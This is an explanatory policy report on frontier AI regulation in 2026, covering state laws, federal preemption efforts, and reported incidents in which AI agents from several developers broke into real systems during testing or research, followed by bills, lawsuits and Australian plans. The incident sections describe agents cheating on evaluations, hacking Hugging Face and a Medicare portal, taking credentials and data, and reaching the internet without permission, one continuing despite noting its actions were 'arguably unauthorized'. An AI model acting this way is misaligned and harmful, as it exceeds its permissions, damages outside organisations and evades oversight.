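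The unfair competition law caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court can decide what counts as one violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. Bonta is also asking for repayment of profits and for court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not specifically provide for. A general law against deception can therefore allow broader remedies than a law written for AI, but only after something has gone wrong.

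### Attempts to override state law

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill that autumn.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to list the state laws they considered too burdensome, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It could not repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

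The main argument for overriding state laws is that a company should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. This argument is reasonable in general but weaker for frontier models, because the three laws share their definitions and most of their duties. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's as well. A federal ban on state laws would also leave nothing in their place unless Congress passed its own.

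All three states have prepared for that possibility. They let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a state-approved federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. These clauses make it easy for Congress to replace the state laws with something equally strong. They don't protect against a weaker federal law that expressly overrides the states, and California's lawmakers acknowledged in the text of their law that it would have to yield.

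## What followed when AI agents broke into real systems

The European Union and California had already passed laws on frontier AI when AI agents from four developers entered other organisations' computer systems in 2026. The reported damage was limited, but within months several governments wanted stricter rules. Some of the new measures were already in draft when the first intrusion became public, and others owed at least as much to the worry that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. The sequence therefore only partly resembles the history of chemicals law, in which damage came before regulation.

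### Hugging Face

The first intrusion to become public was at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

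Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from 26 August, reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Most had already found an answer by cheating, but believed they also had to show a proper solution. OpenAI's scoring did not check for one, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

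Between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI's customers lost no data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model that had driven the attack, and delayed some of its training.

OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. But an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's July statement described the test environment as "highly isolated". The public learned only in August that an agent had first reached the internet on 26 May, eight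 weeks before that statement.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the government did not know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked this agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test, and it ran without the safeguards that public models usually have. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

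OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the intrusion on 24 September, he also believed it had exposed no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI had recorded the case internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

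The agency therefore waited 83 days to hear from OpenAI, which knew about the intrusion for at least 29 of them. A five-day reporting deadline, like the one for cybersecurity breaches in the EU's code of practice, would have brought the email forward by more than three weeks. It would not have shortened the earlier period of up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. Shortening that period would take a rule requiring developers to monitor what their agents do.

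### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. The search began on 23 July and found three cases by the next day. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. In all three cases, an outside company had built the test, and the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

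In the most serious case, the model got into the systems of a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another, a model put harmful software online, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems. In the third case, the model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other.

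In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as severe. In July the company had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and reckless in pursuing their tasks.

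Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. OpenAI's first statement also left out important facts. If a law requires companies to report within days, their first reports will therefore often be incomplete, and regulators would need a second report, or access to the records, to find out what happened. Both companies brought in the non-profit METR to investigate, although no regulator had ordered them to.

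Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed an intrusion by one of its models. The following month, The Indian Express reported one by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. In this case, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

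The delays in the best-documented cases were long:

| Developer | When | Who was affected | Most serious known effect | Time until the developer told them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January | Outside organisations | Unauthorised access | Six months or more |
| Anthropic | From April | Three organisations | Bulk download of user data and deleted records at one company | About three to four months for the earliest |
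| OpenAI | 19 June | Services Australia | Non-public data taken from the portal | 83 days |
| OpenAI | 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Some private data taken; full control of one server | About eight days, though Hugging Face had noticed first |

Harm can lead to a rule only if somebody notices it. The January case could not have influenced any legislature before August, because even Anthropic did not know about it. Hugging Face detected its intruders, and several of the other cases were found only because developers then reviewed their records. If Hugging Face had missed the attack too, lawmakers might have believed throughout the autumn that such intrusions were still hypothetical.

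### What governments proposed

The first response in Washington was the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. They named the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

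The bill would also require developers to report some incidents, including those in which a model hides its actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so on a plain reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident that the sponsors cited. Similarly, in 1976 Congress passed a chemicals law that excluded pesticides, even though the pesticide Kepone had helped build support for it.

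Two later steps also have no legal force so far. In September, 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement on AI, and in November California put forward new proposals. The voluntary accord between the White House and six companies dates from 29 September.

Australia's response was the most closely tied to one event. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review of how its agencies would handle an AI-driven cyber incident. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a plan for new legislation. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that six planned safety duties would apply to any developer of the most advanced models that wants to operate in the country.

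According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that broke its safety and security obligations, refused independent checks of its models or failed to report a cybersecurity incident quickly. The government's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The review also suggested a new crime of failure to prevent harm, which could apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

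None of this is law yet. The government expects to legislate in 2027 but had set no date for introducing a bill when it announced the plan. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to test the models would come from. That is a fair question for any country without a frontier developer, since most experienced testers work elsewhere.

Members of the United States Congress had made three further proposals by 4 December. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

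| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced on 23 July | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful models when ordered |
| Australia's six duties | Announced on 10 November; no bill yet | Independent checks, rapid reporting of incidents, a regulator with penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed, not law | Federal testing and power to block models; no binding safety standards |
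| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed, not law | Approval before an advanced model goes on sale |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsor will have to introduce it again in the new Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after the president signed it. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

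### A lawsuit under existing law

A court can act without waiting for a legislature. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. LASST wants a court order against further intrusions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

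LASST relies on California's law against computer crime, which dates from 1987. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central charge, that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else to. The lack of permission should be easy to prove, since OpenAI has described the access in its own reports. Knowledge will be much harder to prove, because nobody has suggested that an employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's security alert came six days after the main intrusion.

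LASST argues that OpenAI knew beforehand that its agents were out of control. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation that the company failed to rein in hundreds of agents running without proper safeguards. OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May gives some support to LASST's claim. But a company may know that its agents have misused its own network without knowing that they will attack somebody else's. A judge might find such a company careless, or even reckless, and still not find that it knew an attack would happen.

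One agent wrote in its own records that what it was doing at Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Courts often treat what an employee learns at work as something the employer knows. If a court extended that principle to AI agents, LASST would have a much easier case, but a judge may hesitate to treat an AI agent as an employee.

A second law helps LASST because it stops OpenAI from escaping responsibility merely by blaming its agents. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly.

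LASST also has to explain why it is entitled to sue. The 2026 law concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the computer-crime law lets the owner or lessee of a system sue if they suffer damage or loss. The systems were Hugging Face's, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the plaintiff as a public interest law group. The case could fail on this point before a judge considers what OpenAI knew.

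Hugging Face has an obvious reason to avoid a legal fight with OpenAI. It worked with OpenAI on the investigation and gained access to models that help it defend its systems, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. A victim that depends on frontier developers, or does business with them, may prefer help to compensation. If so, victims' lawsuits will deter developers less than the size of the harm suggests. A regulator or an attorney general does not have that incentive, and California's attorney general brought his own case against OpenAI in November.

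The difficulty of proving what a company knew may also explain part of Australia's plan. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the proposed offence of failing to prevent harm, prosecutors could ask whether a company's precautions were reasonable, whatever it knew about a particular attack. The SAFE AI Act would address the same problem by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions.

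### Cause and coincidence

Some measures linked to the Hugging Face intrusion were not responses to it. The AI Kill Switch Act cites the intrusion, but its draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced anything. The sponsors had already chosen their remedy, so the intrusion did not prompt the bill, though it may help the bill as an example. This also explains why the bill's reporting duty fits the incident so badly. The lawsuit over Hugging Face depends partly on California's bar on blaming an autonomous AI, which took effect six months before the attack.

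The planned industry authority also grew out of an earlier proposal for a standards body, which Demis Hassabis published on 14 July, two days before the first break-in was disclosed. The break-ins probably made other companies more willing to listen, but they cannot have given him the idea.

In Australia, the incident shaped a policy that was already being developed. The government had announced national standards for AI by mid-July, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) records that the government published priorities for consumer safety on 20 July and that parliament appointed a committee on AI on 20 August. All of this happened before OpenAI's email of 10 September, so Australia would probably have passed some new rules on AI without the Medicare case.

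The incident helps explain why the government chose a dedicated regulator. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on the website of an independent member of parliament, quotes the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, as saying in July that the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator". Four months later the government wanted a specialised body with its own penalties. The duty to report incidents quickly also matches what had gone wrong, and the proposed criminal offence came from a review that the government ordered because of the intrusion.

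Ministers had another reason to worry about AI and cybersecurity in those four months besides the Medicare case. In October, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers using AI found serious flaws in a common programming language, although Burke did not mention this on 10 November. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare intrusion "minor" and justified the new rules partly by the chance of something worse elsewhere. Even the proposal with the clearest link to an incident is therefore mostly about harm that has not happened.

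It is harder to tell whether the break-ins led to the three proposals in Congress. By the time Transformer compared the proposals, lawmakers had heard about the break-ins for months, but they had also heard warnings about AI that speeds up AI research. Those warnings were the main subject of the letter that frontier developers' employees published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In September, Dario Amodei cited both the break-ins and the speeding up of AI research when he called for a slower pace.

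The SAFE AI Act seems to reflect both concerns. Its provision on liability for what a model does to outsiders would apply directly to a case like Hugging Face. Its limit on how fast capabilities grow resembles Amodei's proposals for controlling the pace of development. That limit would have done little to stop the intrusions, which better isolation and monitoring might have prevented. These similarities do not prove where the drafters got their ideas. The joint statement by 21 countries and California's November proposals also came after the disclosures, but timing alone is weak evidence that the break-ins caused them.

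The companies' own responses are the easiest to trace. Anthropic says it searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI tightened its test environments and delayed training within weeks. Both companies could act faster than any parliament because they controlled the systems and needed nobody's agreement. For the same reason, they can reverse these measures unless one of the proposed laws takes effect first.
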